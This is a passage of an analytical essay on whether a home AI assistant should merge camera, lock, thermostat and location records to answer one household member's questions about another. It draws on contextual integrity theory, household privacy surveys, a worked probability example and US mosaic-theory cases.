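# Should an AI assistant with sensor access refuse to combine data across a household's devices?

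## What a home assistant can see and what it means to combine it

A home assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out commands about a house, by voice or through an app. It works through the devices its owner has connected, such as cameras, locks, speakers, thermostats and phones. For about a decade, people mostly used these programs to play music, set timers and control lights. Since 2025, the large vendors have been rebuilding them on language models, which can interpret what the devices record as well as operate them. An owner can now ask what happened at home during the day, or when a particular person came to the door.

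Many of these questions concern someone else in the house. A partner, lodger, teenager or cleaner appears in the recordings whether or not they had any say in buying the camera. Should the assistant answer everything the owner asks about them? The problem is most serious when the assistant combines records from several devices into one account of a person's evening, because that account can reveal more than any single record.

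### What the products do

Google calls its current assistant Gemini for Home. It launched in early access in October 2025, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more* (Schenck, 2026) gives summer 2027 as the end date for the older Google Assistant.

Most of what is new concerns cameras. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes software that writes a sentence about each recorded event ("dog barking and digging in garden") where the app used to show a generic label. It also sends a short version as a phone notification. Every evening, Home Brief provides a written summary of the day. Ask Home lets users search past video in everyday language, and Google's sample searches include "Unfamiliar visitor" and "When did the dog walker come by?" If the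 owner has switched on a camera's microphone, the descriptions can also mention footsteps, breaking glass, or screaming and crying, but not what anyone said. Only adults with administrator rights over the home can use these features, and they need the more expensive of Google's two subscriptions.

The descriptions can include names. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* explains that once a user labels a face, every Nest camera in the home uses the same library of faces, which all members of the home can open. When a face is out of view, the software uses body size and clothing colour instead. McNeal (2026), in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*, dates this addition to June 2026. Users can also tell the assistant facts about the household. In its release notes, Google (2026) gives the example "our nanny's name is Alice", which lets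 the assistant look for Alice's face when someone asks about the nanny. Google suggests questions such as "When did the nanny come home?" and "Where is my wife's car?" Its shopping site gives the example of a customer asking when their brother Keith was at the front door, and the assistant replying that Keith was there, holding a package, on Thursday at 12:02 PM.

Amazon splits similar functions between Ring, its camera company, and Alexa+, its assistant. Ring's *Familiar Faces* describes alerts that read "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door", and a filter that shows every video of a chosen person. The feature is off until the account owner turns it on. Only the owner can manage the library of up to 50 people, although anyone who shares the account sees the names. Ring advises owners to notify the people they save, and does not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas, Portland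 (Oregon) or Quebec because of local laws. Ring also advertises search across up to 180 days of footage. Alexa+ lets people ask about camera events by voice, and one sample question in Amazon's *Use Camera Event Summaries with Alexa+* is "Was there any activity around my house on Tuesday?"

In June, Prospero (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google* that Apple was also adding more descriptive alerts to HomeKit Secure Video, its service for home cameras.

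All of that relies on cameras. Broader access arrived on 16 September 2026, when Google opened early access to Home MCP, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Home MCP lets another company's agent reach every device in a Google home and each device's event history. Google's examples of what early testers have built include summaries of footage across cameras, a count of the week's laundry loads, and an agent that tells a parent what the children did when they got home and supplies the clips. Agents cannot unlock doors. Setup is fiddly because the user has to create a developer project and configure login credentials, though Google suggests having the agent do it. So far, only US subscribers to the $20-a-month plan can try Home MCP.

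Home Assistant, an open-source system that hobbyists run in place of a vendor's app, allows at least as much access. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, an agent such as ChatGPT or Claude may use every set of tools unless the owner restricts its access, and one set lets it read all devices, logs and history.

### Alex, Sam and Tuesday night

Alex and Sam are an invented couple. Their home has a doorbell camera, a smart lock on the front door, a kitchen speaker and a thermostat with a motion sensor. Alex set up these devices and holds the account that controls them. Sam's phone also shares its location with Alex.

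Each of these produces a stream, the data that one device or account generates over time. The camera produces dated clips, the lock logs when the door opened and closed, and the thermostat registers movement in its room. The speaker's stream contains less than people tend to assume. Google promises to send audio from its devices only when someone addresses the assistant or uses a feature that needs sound, so a Google speaker's stream would mostly be a history of requests, such as a playlist at eight and a timer at half past. Sam's phone supplies places and times.

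On Wednesday Alex asks the assistant to work out who Sam had over on Tuesday night and how long they stayed.

A request like this involves four roles. The account holder is the person whose account controls the devices and the assistant, and the requester is the person asking. The subject is the person the information is about. A bystander is someone a device records who neither owns nor controls it. On Wednesday, Alex is both account holder and requester. Sam and the visitor are each both a subject and a bystander. The visitor may never have noticed the camera, and the visitor's name is one of the two things Alex wants to find out.

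Who fills each role depends on the request. If Alex asks what time Alex got home on Monday, Alex is the account holder, requester and subject, and it's hard to see who could object. If Sam asks the kitchen speaker who just rang the bell, the request comes from someone without an account. Such requests are ordinary, since Google extended its voice assistant to the whole family, including children, in June 2026, as McNeal reported. A home can also have more than one account holder. Schenck mentions an update for households that have made several people administrators.

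The roles don't specify why someone is asking. Alex might ask the assistant the same question after finding a laptop missing, or as another step in policing whom Sam sees.

### Five things an assistant can do with the streams

"Using sensor data" covers several different operations, and a rule that treats them alike will go wrong somewhere.

| Operation | What the assistant does | An example from Alex and Sam's home |
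|---|---|---|
| Fetching one record | Returns a single entry from one stream | Is the front door locked? |
| Summarising one stream | Condenses many entries from one device | What did the doorbell camera record on Tuesday? |
| Cross-device aggregation | Merges two or more streams into one answer about a person, event or routine | A timeline of Tuesday evening from the camera, the lock and the motion sensor |
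| Inferring an unrecorded fact | States something that no device recorded | The visitor stayed about three and a half hours |
| Standing monitoring | Watches for a future event and sends an alert | Tell me whenever Sam has someone over |

Alex's request requires both aggregation and inference. The doorbell camera may show somebody arriving, and the clip will already include a name if Alex has labelled that face. But the camera can easily miss a departure, and no device in the house measures the length of a visit, so the assistant has to infer how long the guest stayed from the clip, the lock's log and the motion readings. An agent connected through Home MCP could do that today if the lock and the thermostat are part of the Google home. It would need a separate connection to get Sam's location.

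Retrieving a single record can be more harmful than combining data from several devices. Answering "What time was Keith at the front door?" takes only one record, but it reveals where a named man was. Merging the thermostat's readings with the lock's log to find out why the heating bill went up may reveal very little about anyone.

Products can also cross the boundaries between the table's categories. Home Brief covers every camera for which the administrator has turned on the features. Alex's home has one camera, so the evening summary condenses one stream. If a second camera were added in the hallway, the same feature would merge two streams with no change in its settings. Any rule based on the number of devices will have to account for this.

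The weakest form of aggregation lists the devices' records side by side without merging them. The Activity tab in the Google Home app, as Google describes it, already does this for events from cameras, speakers and thermostats, and the user can filter them by device, type and date. Alex could select Tuesday and read down the list. So a refusal by the assistant would not put the records out of Alex's reach, as anyone who thinks the assistant should comply can fairly point out. The assistant would add the work of reading and interpreting the records, which is the disputed part of Alex's request. Google promotes the assistant for doing this work, and its *Gemini for Home* criticizes older alerts for "leaving the burden on you to be a detective".

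Some systems combine data across devices without giving anyone information about the household. Google's Home/Away Assist, for example, uses activity sensors in several devices to detect when everyone has left, then changes how the devices behave. It lowers the temperature but doesn't report who left or when, so it falls outside cross-device aggregation as defined here.

Inference is more common in these products than their advertising suggests. A camera that identifies someone by the colour of their coat is making an inference. Someone who asks about "my wife's car" may be using the car to find out about their wife. Inferences can also be wrong. Ring warns that distance, poor light, masks and quick movement all lead to misidentification, and that its older cameras recognise faces only within about two metres. When Home Brief was new, in October 2025, some users reported "ghost sightings"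 in its summaries and said that it misidentified animals and objects, according to Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (2025). The software has had a year of updates since, but if an assistant gives Alex the wrong name for Tuesday's visitor, it could still cause a quarrel, or something worse, about someone who wasn't there.

Standing monitoring differs from the rest because the requester asks once and keeps getting answers. Since May 2026, a Google user has been able to describe an event in plain words, such as "Luke gets out of car" (an example from Google's release notes), and have the home react whenever a camera detects it. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers, and Nest camera fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that by November, outside agents connected through Home MCP could create and change these automations.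 Ring offers a version that needs no description. Its cameras learn what is normal for a home and send an alert when something differs, so if Sam seldom has guests, a visit could trigger an alert.

As that last feature shows, a rule about requests leaves a gap, because some of these products report on people when nobody has asked. Google describes Home Brief as arriving "proactively". Once an administrator has turned on the camera features, it comes every evening. The administrator can silence the notification, but can end the summary only by turning those features off on every camera. A sample published by Google includes a line about someone in a white T-shirt opening the door. Alex might therefore learn on Tuesday night, without asking, that a person in a green coat had come to the house at twenty to eight. If the assistant declined Alex's question on Wednesday, it would be withholding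 information that the same product had partly provided the evening before.

### The question

Public debate about smart homes has often focused on what data vendors such as Google and Amazon collect and whom they pass it to, and the companies' promises mostly address the same concerns. Google promises never to sell personal information, to keep video, audio recordings and sensor readings out of its advertising, and to share them with outside services only if the user "or a member of your home" gives permission. It could keep all of these promises and still tell Alex who visited Sam. The promises protect the household from the company, as if its members all wanted the same thing.

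The question here is narrower. An assistant that can read several data streams in a home may be asked for something about another person whom the devices recorded there. When should it refuse, answer in part, ask for that person's agreement first, or comply? Refusing can fail the person asking. An assistant that won't tell a parent whether the children got home has failed at one of the jobs people bought it for. Keverenge counts "fewer unhelpful refusals" among the improvements in Google's November update, and those were refusals of everyday smart-home commands. Complying, however, can harm Sam and the visitor, who are not part of the conversation. Whether they have a complaint depends on what people who share a home may expect to learn about one another, and the theory of contextual integrity sets out to describe such expectations.

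## Contextual integrity and what household members accept

The theory of contextual integrity began with the puzzle of why people object to cameras pointed at public streets. Anyone standing on a street can see who walks down it, so on most older accounts of privacy the cameras take nothing private. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that people have good reason to object. She proposed that privacy is preserved when information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Her proposal builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's view that different spheres of life have their own rules about who should get what.

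The 2004 version of contextual integrity had two kinds of norm, which Zimmer summarised in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005). Norms of appropriateness cover what is fitting to reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution cover how that information may be passed on. A patient can properly tell a doctor about a drinking problem, but the doctor breaks a norm of distribution by then telling the patient's employer.

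Later versions of contextual integrity describe every flow of information by five parameters. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists them as the subject, the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. When someone applies to rent a flat, the applicant is both subject and sender, the building's owner is the recipient, and the information type is income and debts. The transmission principle might be that the owner keeps the figures in confidence. Few people would say this invades the applicant's privacy, but most would say so if the owner then showed the same figures to the neighbours.

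The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Consent is the best-known example, and many privacy policies treat it as the only one that matters. Nissenbaum's list also includes notice, legal compulsion, sale, and reciprocity, where each side learns about the other. Consent itself varies, since a parent or guardian may have to give it instead of the subject.

In Nissenbaum's theory, privacy is not the same as secrecy, so a couple who know nearly everything about each other's day may have lost no privacy. She also warns against thinking of a context as a place. Alex and Sam's house contains a relationship between partners, a friendship between Sam and the visitor, and, on days when a cleaner comes, a job. Each has its own norms, so "what is normal at home" doesn't specify which norms apply.

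Applying the theory to a new practice takes two steps. The evaluator first describes the practice by its five parameters and compares it with the norms people already follow in that setting. A mismatch provisionally counts as a violation, because Nissenbaum presumes that existing norms reflect a compromise people have already reached. But rejecting every departure from custom would rule out good ones too, so the evaluator then considers the interests of everyone affected, general values such as autonomy and fairness, and the purposes of the setting.

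The theory is distinctive because it appeals to a setting's purposes. Nissenbaum's main example is medicine. One could defend medical confidentiality by weighing the harms of a leak to patients, such as shame or a lost job, against what employers or advertisers would gain. She adds that patients who expect leaks will lie to their doctors or stay away, which makes medicine less effective and harms other people's health too. The same reasoning can also support disclosures the patient doesn't want. A doctor who reports a contagious disease to health officials may still be serving the purposes of medicine.

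In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, translated part of the theory into formal logic. Ordinary access-control rules mostly specify who may open which record. The norms in this framework can also depend on whom the information is about, how it travels, and what people have done before or must do afterwards. For example, a norm could allow Alex to learn who visited once Sam has agreed, which a settings page that only matches users to devices cannot express.

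### Alex's request in five parts

Without any devices, Alex would have learned about Tuesday night from Sam. That ordinary exchange is the natural baseline for exchanges that involve devices.

| Parameter | Sam mentions it over breakfast | One doorbell clip | The merged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sam and the visitor | The visitor | Sam and the visitor |
| Sender | Sam | The camera | The assistant |
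| Recipient | Alex, as Sam's partner | Alex, as someone who lives there | Alex, as Sam's partner |
| Information type | Whatever Sam chooses to tell | Someone stood at the front door at 7:40 pm | Who Sam's guest was, and that they stayed about three and a half hours |
| Transmission principle | Sam tells it freely and can ask Alex the same | The visitor came to the door and expected someone to look | Alex asks without Sam or the visitor knowing, and Sam can't do the same to Alex |

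People who live in a house may see who rang the bell. Few norms of domestic life are more secure than that one, and the clip fits it. (If Alex has labelled the visitor's face, the clip also carries a name, and the information type has shifted before the assistant merges anything.)

Alex receives both the clip and the merged answer, but almost everything else about the two flows of information differs. Even Alex's capacity as recipient changes, which matters because Nissenbaum defines recipients by their roles. An access-control system would not detect the difference, because Alex has permission to open each of the records.

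The merged answer is closer in subject matter to the breakfast conversation, but Sam is no longer the sender. At breakfast, Sam could say that a friend came by without saying which friend or how late it got. Most people leave things out when they describe an evening, usually for mundane reasons, and the assistant doesn't know what Sam would have left out.

Alex could reply that partners are supposed to tell each other things, so the assistant only supplied what Sam ought to have mentioned. Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) names openness between spouses as one of the strong norms of marriage, along with confidentiality towards outsiders. But the openness Diamantis describes is reciprocal, and Sam has no account with which to question the devices about Alex's evening, as Alex can about Sam's. Nissenbaum notices the same loss of reciprocity in public video surveillance,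 where the people on camera can no longer see who is looking at them.

On the first step, the merged answer looks like a breach, though that is open to dispute. The second step depends heavily on why Alex wants to know. If a laptop has gone missing, both partners have an interest in finding out who was in the house, and so, to some extent, does an innocent visitor. But suppose Alex dislikes Sam having friends over. If Sam comes to expect that Alex will have the assistant reconstruct each evening, Sam may stop inviting people, meet them somewhere else, or lie about it, much as patients do when they can't trust a doctor to be discreet. That damages the trust the relationship depends on, and the visitor loses something too.

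All five parameters are the same in those two cases, which looks like a gap in the theory. Nissenbaum reports that Anupam Datta, who co-wrote the 2006 formalisation, has urged her to add a parameter for how the recipient uses the information, and that she increasingly agrees. One can also treat purpose as part of the transmission principle, as some of the household surveys do. Either way, an assistant that considers only who is asking, whom the record is about and what kind of record it is will treat the two cases alike.

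### Does anything flow if Alex owns the devices?

Alex bought the camera, the lock and the thermostat, pays for the subscription, and could open every one of these records by hand. Information can't flow to someone who already has it. On this view the assistant is a reading aid, and Alex is only thinking about Alex's own data. (What the law lets Alex record in the first place is a separate matter.)

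Nissenbaum rejects the commercial form of this argument. Companies that hold data lawfully tend to assume that inferring something new from it compromises nobody's privacy, and their defenders appeal to a right to reason and to use what one owns. In her counterexample, the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only if the user posts it. If the company infers it from the user's network of friends, it breaches that norm, even though it held the list of friends legitimately. An inferred fact is its own type of information, so it has its own norm. By the same reasoning, if Alex would ordinarily hear about Sam's guests from Sam, Alex's claim to the lock's log doesn't extend to inferences about how long they stayed.

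The thermostat example strengthens this reply. Nissenbaum identifies motion detectors and bare GPS coordinates as a problem for her theory because their readings seem to mean nothing by themselves, so no norm covers them. Movement in the living room at ten to eleven isn't about anyone in particular. If the only flow of information took place when the sensor registered that movement, no norm would ever apply to it. The reading becomes information about Sam's guest when the assistant combines it with the doorbell clip and the lock's log. A norm about guests could first apply at that point, which is also when Alex learns something new.

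Ownership is still relevant. Nissenbaum lists "entitled" among the transmission principles, and having bought the camera is a fair basis for wanting to know who comes to the door. But ownership bears on only one of the five parameters. The argument from ownership is much stronger for a clip that Alex has already watched, because an assistant that finds it again gives Alex no new information, and this could hardly be called a new flow.

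Contextual integrity creates a difficulty for anyone who wants the assistant to decline, because the theory evaluates the arrival of the information, and it doesn't much matter who inferred it. If Alex had spent half an hour with the Activity tab and worked out when the guest left, the same fact would have reached the same person, again without Sam's knowledge. Either Alex would have done something wrong too, or there must be some further reason, which the theory's five parameters don't supply, why the assistant in particular shouldn't help.

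### What people say they would accept

The first step of the test requires facts about existing norms, which researchers have tried to find with vignette surveys. Participants read a short imagined situation and rate it. The researchers vary one detail at a time to see which details change the ratings.

*Contextualizing Interpersonal Data Sharing in Smart Homes* (He, Reitinger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the household surveys, with 1,992 participants in the United States. Each participant owned the device in question and imagined a new feature for sharing its data. The researchers assigned one of 11 recipients, such as a spouse, a babysitter or a landlord, and one of 18 data types from six devices, then asked how comfortable the participant would be with sharing that data with that recipient.

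The recipient mattered most. The odds that a participant felt comfortable were about 27 times higher for a spouse or partner than for a neighbour, who ranked last. They were 12 times higher for the participant's child, 11 times higher for a roommate, and three to four times higher for babysitters and handypersons. The odds for landlords, insurers and the police did not clearly differ from those for a neighbour. An earlier survey by Abdi and colleagues (2021) covered a similar range of recipients, but only for voice assistants. Its answers also depended on who would receive the data and on what terms.

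The survey's participants were all in Alex's position, the primary user deciding whether to let somebody else see the home's data. Their answers about spouses show that Alex would probably be happy to share the doorbell footage with Sam, but not whether Sam would mind Alex looking through it. The findings on permission have the same limit, because the approval in question was the primary user's own. Among people who were uneasy at first, 51% became at least somewhat comfortable if access required explicit approval, and among those who had been comfortable, 47% became uncomfortable without it.

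*Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) examines the other end of the flow. Its 761 participants, also in the United States, imagined being either the owner of a device or a bystander whom it recorded. Each considered one device (a camera, a speaker or a lock) in one situation: a shared rental, a night at a friend's house, an Airbnb stay, or domestic work in an employer's home. They then rated how acceptable it would be for data about the bystander to go to various recipients for various purposes. The recipients included the device's owner.

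Purpose mattered about as much as the recipient. Compared with keeping people in the home safe, the odds of a more favourable rating were 68% lower for enforcing house rules and 82% lower for monitoring someone's work. Only investigating a crime rated better than safety, with odds 77% higher. In most cases, participants in the bystander's role accepted the owner as a recipient for safety, a criminal investigation and fixing the device, but for little else. Those in the owner's role accepted more purposes, including monitoring work and sharing a memory, especially when they imagined the bystander as an employee or a paying guest.

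Finding Alex's missing laptop therefore falls under the purpose people accept most readily. The list doesn't include finding out whom Sam sees, and participants gave low ratings to the closest purposes on it, house rules and monitoring work. But a requester can claim any purpose, and the participants were rating purposes that the researchers had stipulated as true.

Telling bystanders about the device made no significant difference to the ratings. Some owners in the vignettes had told the bystander about it and explained what it collected, some had mentioned it without explaining, and some had said nothing. Yet in an open question about what protections bystanders should have, disclosure was the most common answer, at 21%, followed by some way to opt out, at 17%. Only 6% mentioned consent. Apparently people want to know that a camera is there, but knowing doesn't make them more willing to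 have its footage shared. If that holds for couples, Alex can't defend Wednesday's question by pointing out that Sam always knew about the doorbell.

It is unclear whether this holds for couples. Frik and colleagues deliberately studied relationships outside the family because earlier research had focused on families. They cite a survey by Chiang and colleagues that suggests caution. Its participants set stricter consent requirements for devices belonging to people they lived with than for those of a holiday landlord or a maintenance client. Someone may be most willing to share data with a partner and still especially want the partner to ask first.

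### Merged records and people who live together

None of these surveys covers answers that combine data from several devices. He, Reitinger and colleagues asked each participant about one data type, Frik and colleagues asked each participant about one device, and Abdi and colleagues studied one kind of product. A participant might accept the lock's log and the thermostat's readings but reject the timeline an assistant could build from the two, and adding up the separate ratings wouldn't reveal that objection.

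They do contain some indirect evidence. In the 2024 survey, what a record revealed generally mattered more than which device had produced it. The odds of people being comfortable sharing a smart bulb's on/off history were 6.6 times those for camera video, but for occupancy data from the same bulb (whether anyone was home), they were 2.4 times those for video. Across all devices, 59% were uncomfortable sharing occupancy data, compared with 45% for usage history. This fits Nissenbaum's claim that a higher-level fact has its own norm, though the survey wasn't designed to test it.

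Interviews give more direct evidence of what household members accept. In *OurData*, Lee, Ghaiumy Anaraky and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten Korean families, 34 people in all, about three invented households with health trackers, a shared speaker, and home cameras. They encouraged the children to answer first so that the parents wouldn't set the tone. Many participants considered heart rate and sleep figures personal but harmless, but their attitudes changed once a service turned the figures into a diagnosis or a record of someone's mental health. Again, people applied a norm to an inference that they had not applied to the data behind it, this time while discussing their own families.

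Participants also brought up combined records themselves. One mother observed that combined logs show a household's daily patterns, not only what one person did, and a father in another family worried that all the connected devices might profile his family's routines. It's hard to conclude much about Alex from either remark, because it isn't clear whether they feared an insurer, a hacker, or someone in their own household. The families worried about all of these at one point or another.

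Some of their comments were about each other. A mother said that with home cameras, "only one person gets to watch everyone else". A girl wanted recordings from her room deleted quickly because her parents might look at them later. Lee and colleagues interviewed parents and children together, and acknowledge that this may have kept people from airing real disagreements. Someone whose partner monitored them would be unlikely to say so in that setting. All ten families had two parents and school-aged children, and already used such devices.

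*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied people with less power over the devices around them. The researchers interviewed 18 domestic workers in the United Kingdom about cameras and speakers that interpret what they record, for example by detecting that a baby is crying. They used a different theory, communication privacy management, which concerns how people set and renegotiate boundaries around their own information. The workers distinguished recording from interpretation, a difference the surveys don't capture. One nanny felt that the camera was "watching what kind of person I am", and several workers feared that an employer would treat the camera's log as a performance record and check how fast they had responded to an alert.

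The same workers saw uses for cameras. Footage could settle an argument about what had happened with a child, and some felt safer with cameras in hallways if the employer had explained them. Several workers controlled the devices in their own homes. One said that family members sometimes looked in on each other by camera but that "secretly monitoring each other goes against what we value". In another worker's family, the father was the sole administrator and saw this as his right as head of the household, so these two families would give Alex opposite answers.

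### Objections to relying on household norms

Families like these make it doubtful that there is a household norm to consult. People in the Korean interviews disagreed even about which data belongs to the family. A boy said that footage of everyone doing their own thing didn't count as family data, while a mother thought that anything all of them could open did. One father compared shared data to a membership, in which people know that they belong and have equal rights. By that standard, the records in Alex's home aren't shared. One research project on contextual integrity also found the theory's notion of a norm difficult to define precisely, according to SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #6*, a bulletin on security research.

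Diamantis, a legal scholar, makes a more damaging version of the complaint. People have to identify a context before they can apply its norms, and the parties will disagree about which context it is. People who search with Google may think of themselves as doing research in a library, while Google regards them as customers or as an audience for advertisers. Alex's household could disagree in the same way. Alex might call Wednesday's question home security, Sam would call it a matter between partners, and the visitor had gone to see a friend. Diamantis is writing about judges who have to decide between companies and consumers, and expects the side with more resources to win the argument over which context applies. An assistant is in a worse position than a judge, because only Alex gets to describe the situation to it.

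Nissenbaum partly answers this. After audiences kept asking her about practices with no obvious precedent, she concluded that an evaluator doesn't need to start from an existing norm and can describe the flow by its five parameters, then go straight to interests, values and purposes. Diamantis considers the dispute over contexts the deeper problem, but also finds the second step indeterminate because the theory lists many values without ranking them. That seems right, since two careful people could agree on every entry in the table above and still disagree about whether Alex should get the answer, because they differ on what partners owe each other.

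However, the objection is weaker against a rule for an assistant than against a legal standard, because a judge must find for one side, while an assistant can also answer in part or suggest that Alex ask Sam. Nissenbaum allows designers to simplify when they know the setting well. In her example, an app for friends, it may be reasonable to require the subject's consent for every flow of information. Sam's consent would satisfy nearly any norm that either partner might plausibly hold, but relying on it would leave the visitor unprotected and assumes that Sam is free to say no.

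Another objection is that the surveys may not measure norms. A norm is something people hold each other to, and an average of private opinions may not capture that. Nissenbaum notes that people commonly meet a breach with surprise, shame or anger, and a rating on a five-point scale is weak evidence that they would react this way. The problem is worse for the 2024 survey, which asked how comfortable participants would be. Someone can be uncomfortable with a practice, such as a medical examination, and still think it proper. Frik and colleagues asked what was acceptable, which is closer, but they concede that telling participants to imagine "you" may have drawn out personal preferences, and that surveys of individuals give an incomplete view of norms, which belong to groups. People may also judge a real case differently from an imagined one.

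These surveys can reasonably be used as evidence only for the first step. They are most informative where people in opposed positions agree. Participants in the owner's role also rejected most purposes, and because owners have the most to gain from a permissive norm, their answers probably reflected more than self-interest. Taking all the factors together, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between owners and bystanders. Elsewhere, however, 44% of participants imagining themselves as owners said a device's owner may pass on data about bystanders, compared with 25% of those imagining themselves as bystanders. A rule based only on account holders' norms would therefore be too permissive by the bystanders' standards.

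People may also accept monitoring because they depend on an employer. Some of the migrant workers in the UK interviews felt unable to refuse a job in a heavily monitored house because they feared losing their visa or future placements. A survey could record that they accepted the monitoring, but it would be wrong to conclude that they endorse it. Diamantis lists McDonald and Forte among the theory's critics because they argue that an analysis based on prevailing norms can overlook people whom those norms already serve badly. Nissenbaum concedes that practices may persist because they suit the powerful, and hopes that the second step will expose such cases. That depends on the evaluator knowing about the imbalance of power, and an assistant may have no sign of one beyond the fact that Alex has an account and Sam doesn't.

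Products can also change the norms. Diamantis predicts that practices which survive their first challenges will merge into the social background, after which the theory offers few grounds for objecting to them. If Home Brief has sent Alex a description of the day's callers every evening for two years, Alex can truthfully say that the household is used to it. But Nissenbaum's presumption in favour of existing norms assumes that they represent a compromise among the people they affect, and Sam never took part in one. The practice continued because Alex turned on a feature and nobody turned it off.

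## Why combined data can reveal more than its parts

If Alex could work out by hand when Sam's guest left, why should it matter that a machine does the work? The usual answer is an argument about aggregation, which has four premises:

1. Merging streams yields facts about a person that no single stream contains.
2. A new fact about a person is a new information flow, so it needs its own justification.
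3. The effort of merging records used to stop most people from doing it.
4. An assistant removes that effort.

If all of this is true, Alex's permission to open each record doesn't settle whether the assistant should combine them.

### What merging adds

Subtracting one device's timestamp from another's can reveal a fact that neither device recorded. On Tuesday, the doorbell camera recorded a guest arriving at 7:40 pm, and the lock logged the door opening at 11:10 pm. If the guest was leaving then, the visit lasted three and a half hours.

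More often, combining data changes how likely something seems. Suppose Alex was away for work one night and later asks whether anyone stayed over with Sam. The numbers here are invented. Someone stays over on 5% of the nights when Alex is away, and the records for this night contain three clues. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears on nights with an overnight visitor than on nights without one. The table shows what Alex would find over 1,000 nights away, 50 of them with a visitor.

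| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Nights with a visitor (of 50) | Nights without (of 950) | Chance that someone stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in the living room after 1 am | 3 | 30 | 190 | about 14% |
| Front door opened after midnight | 4 | 20 | 95 | about 17% |
| Music on the kitchen speaker after 11 pm | 2.5 | 25 | 190 | about 12% |
| All three on the same night | 30 | 6 | about 4 | about 61% |

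Multiplying the odds gives the same result. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying the 1 by 3, 4 and 2.5 changes the odds to 30 to 19. Each clue alone leaves the chance of a visitor below one in five, but together they make a visitor more likely than not.

The multiplication works only if the clues are independent, both on nights with a visitor and on nights without. In real households they probably aren't. When Sam can't sleep, Sam might put on some music, pace the living room and step outside for air, producing all three clues with nobody else in the house. Suppose this happens often enough that the clues coincide on 19 of the 950 nights without a visitor, instead of about 4. Each clue on its own is as informative as before, but the chance that someone stayed when all three appear drops from 61% to 24%. Two devices can also record the same event. If unlocking the door automatically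 starts a playlist, the speaker's history adds no information to the lock's log. In both cases, an assistant that treats every device as independent evidence will be too confident.

The assistant doesn't know how often Sam has overnight guests either. If Sam has them on 1% of these nights, the same three clues imply a 23% probability that a guest stayed over. If Sam has them on 20% of these nights, the probability is 88%. A jealous Alex who tells the assistant that Sam is always having people over is therefore supplying an assumption that leads to the answer Alex fears.

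Even if the clues are independent and the 5% is right, there is a 39% chance that nobody stayed. A wrong answer would harm Sam, and Sam would find it hard to disprove because the only evidence is the records that caused the mistake, which Alex controls. Giving Alex the percentage would be more honest, but people who hear "61%" about their partner rarely feel that the question is still open.

Combining data from a household's devices can reveal new facts, but it can also produce errors that look like facts. It may do neither when Alex only wants to explain a heating bill. Since combined data reveals more than its parts only in some cases, the assistant has to check whether it would for each request.

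### Does a new fact need its own justification?

The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, lists aggregation as one of several privacy problems. His explanation, which appears in Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, is that combined information can reveal facts that a person "did not expect would be known about her" when someone collected the separate pieces. Sam may have agreed to the smart lock to avoid carrying a key, but that agreement did not cover a timeline of Sam's evenings.

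Enterprivacy Consulting Group's chart of the taxonomy gives the example of a credit bureau that combines someone's payment history from several creditors. Lenders have a good reason to want that record, and borrowers who pay on time benefit from it, which is why the premise only requires a justification and doesn't assume there is none. The chart lists distortion, the spreading of false or misleading information about someone, as a separate problem, so a merged answer can wrong Sam whether or not it is accurate.

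Nissenbaum reaches a similar conclusion by treating an inferred fact as its own type of information. An essay from Brookings questions whether "privacy" is the right word for the problem, because much of the data records public events and people often gave it away without thinking. The visitor, for example, stood on a doorstep in view of the street. But the essay still attributes the problem to combining the data, and calling the wrong something else wouldn't make it easier to justify.

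American courts have argued about the same idea under the name "mosaic theory". The leading cases are about what the state may do to a suspect under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, so they don't govern what Alex may ask an assistant. They are still useful because the judges had to explain how observations that are harmless one at a time could be harmful together.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators put a GPS tracker on a car driven by a Washington nightclub owner and followed it for 28 days, collecting over 2,000 pages of location data. An earlier precedent allowed police to track a car on public roads because any passer-by could see it. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) describes how an appeals court still found that the 28 days of tracking were a search. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see one of the trips,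 but the chance of the same stranger seeing all of them was "essentially nil". He added that a series of trips reveals things that no single trip does. For example, one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a trip to a baby supply store a few weeks later suggests she is pregnant.

The Supreme Court upheld the result for the simpler reason that attaching the tracker was a trespass, but five of the nine justices wrote or joined separate opinions sympathetic to Ginsburg's reasoning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012) reprints part of Justice Sotomayor's opinion, in which she asked whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will". In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court considered 12,898 location points, covering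 127 days, that phone companies had handed over about a robbery suspect. It held that obtaining them was a search because people reasonably expect privacy in what the Court, returning to the subject this year, called "the whole of their physical movements".

The case is awkward to cite against Alex because Ginsburg took for granted that a spouse knows the pattern of a partner's days. He wrote that the tracking gave a picture of a man's life that the man expects nobody to have, "short perhaps of his spouse". But Ginsburg also thought the tracking could reveal that someone is "an unfaithful husband", which he would hardly have expected the man's wife to know already. He may have meant only that spouses learn a lot by living together, which is different from one spouse compiling an account from devices.

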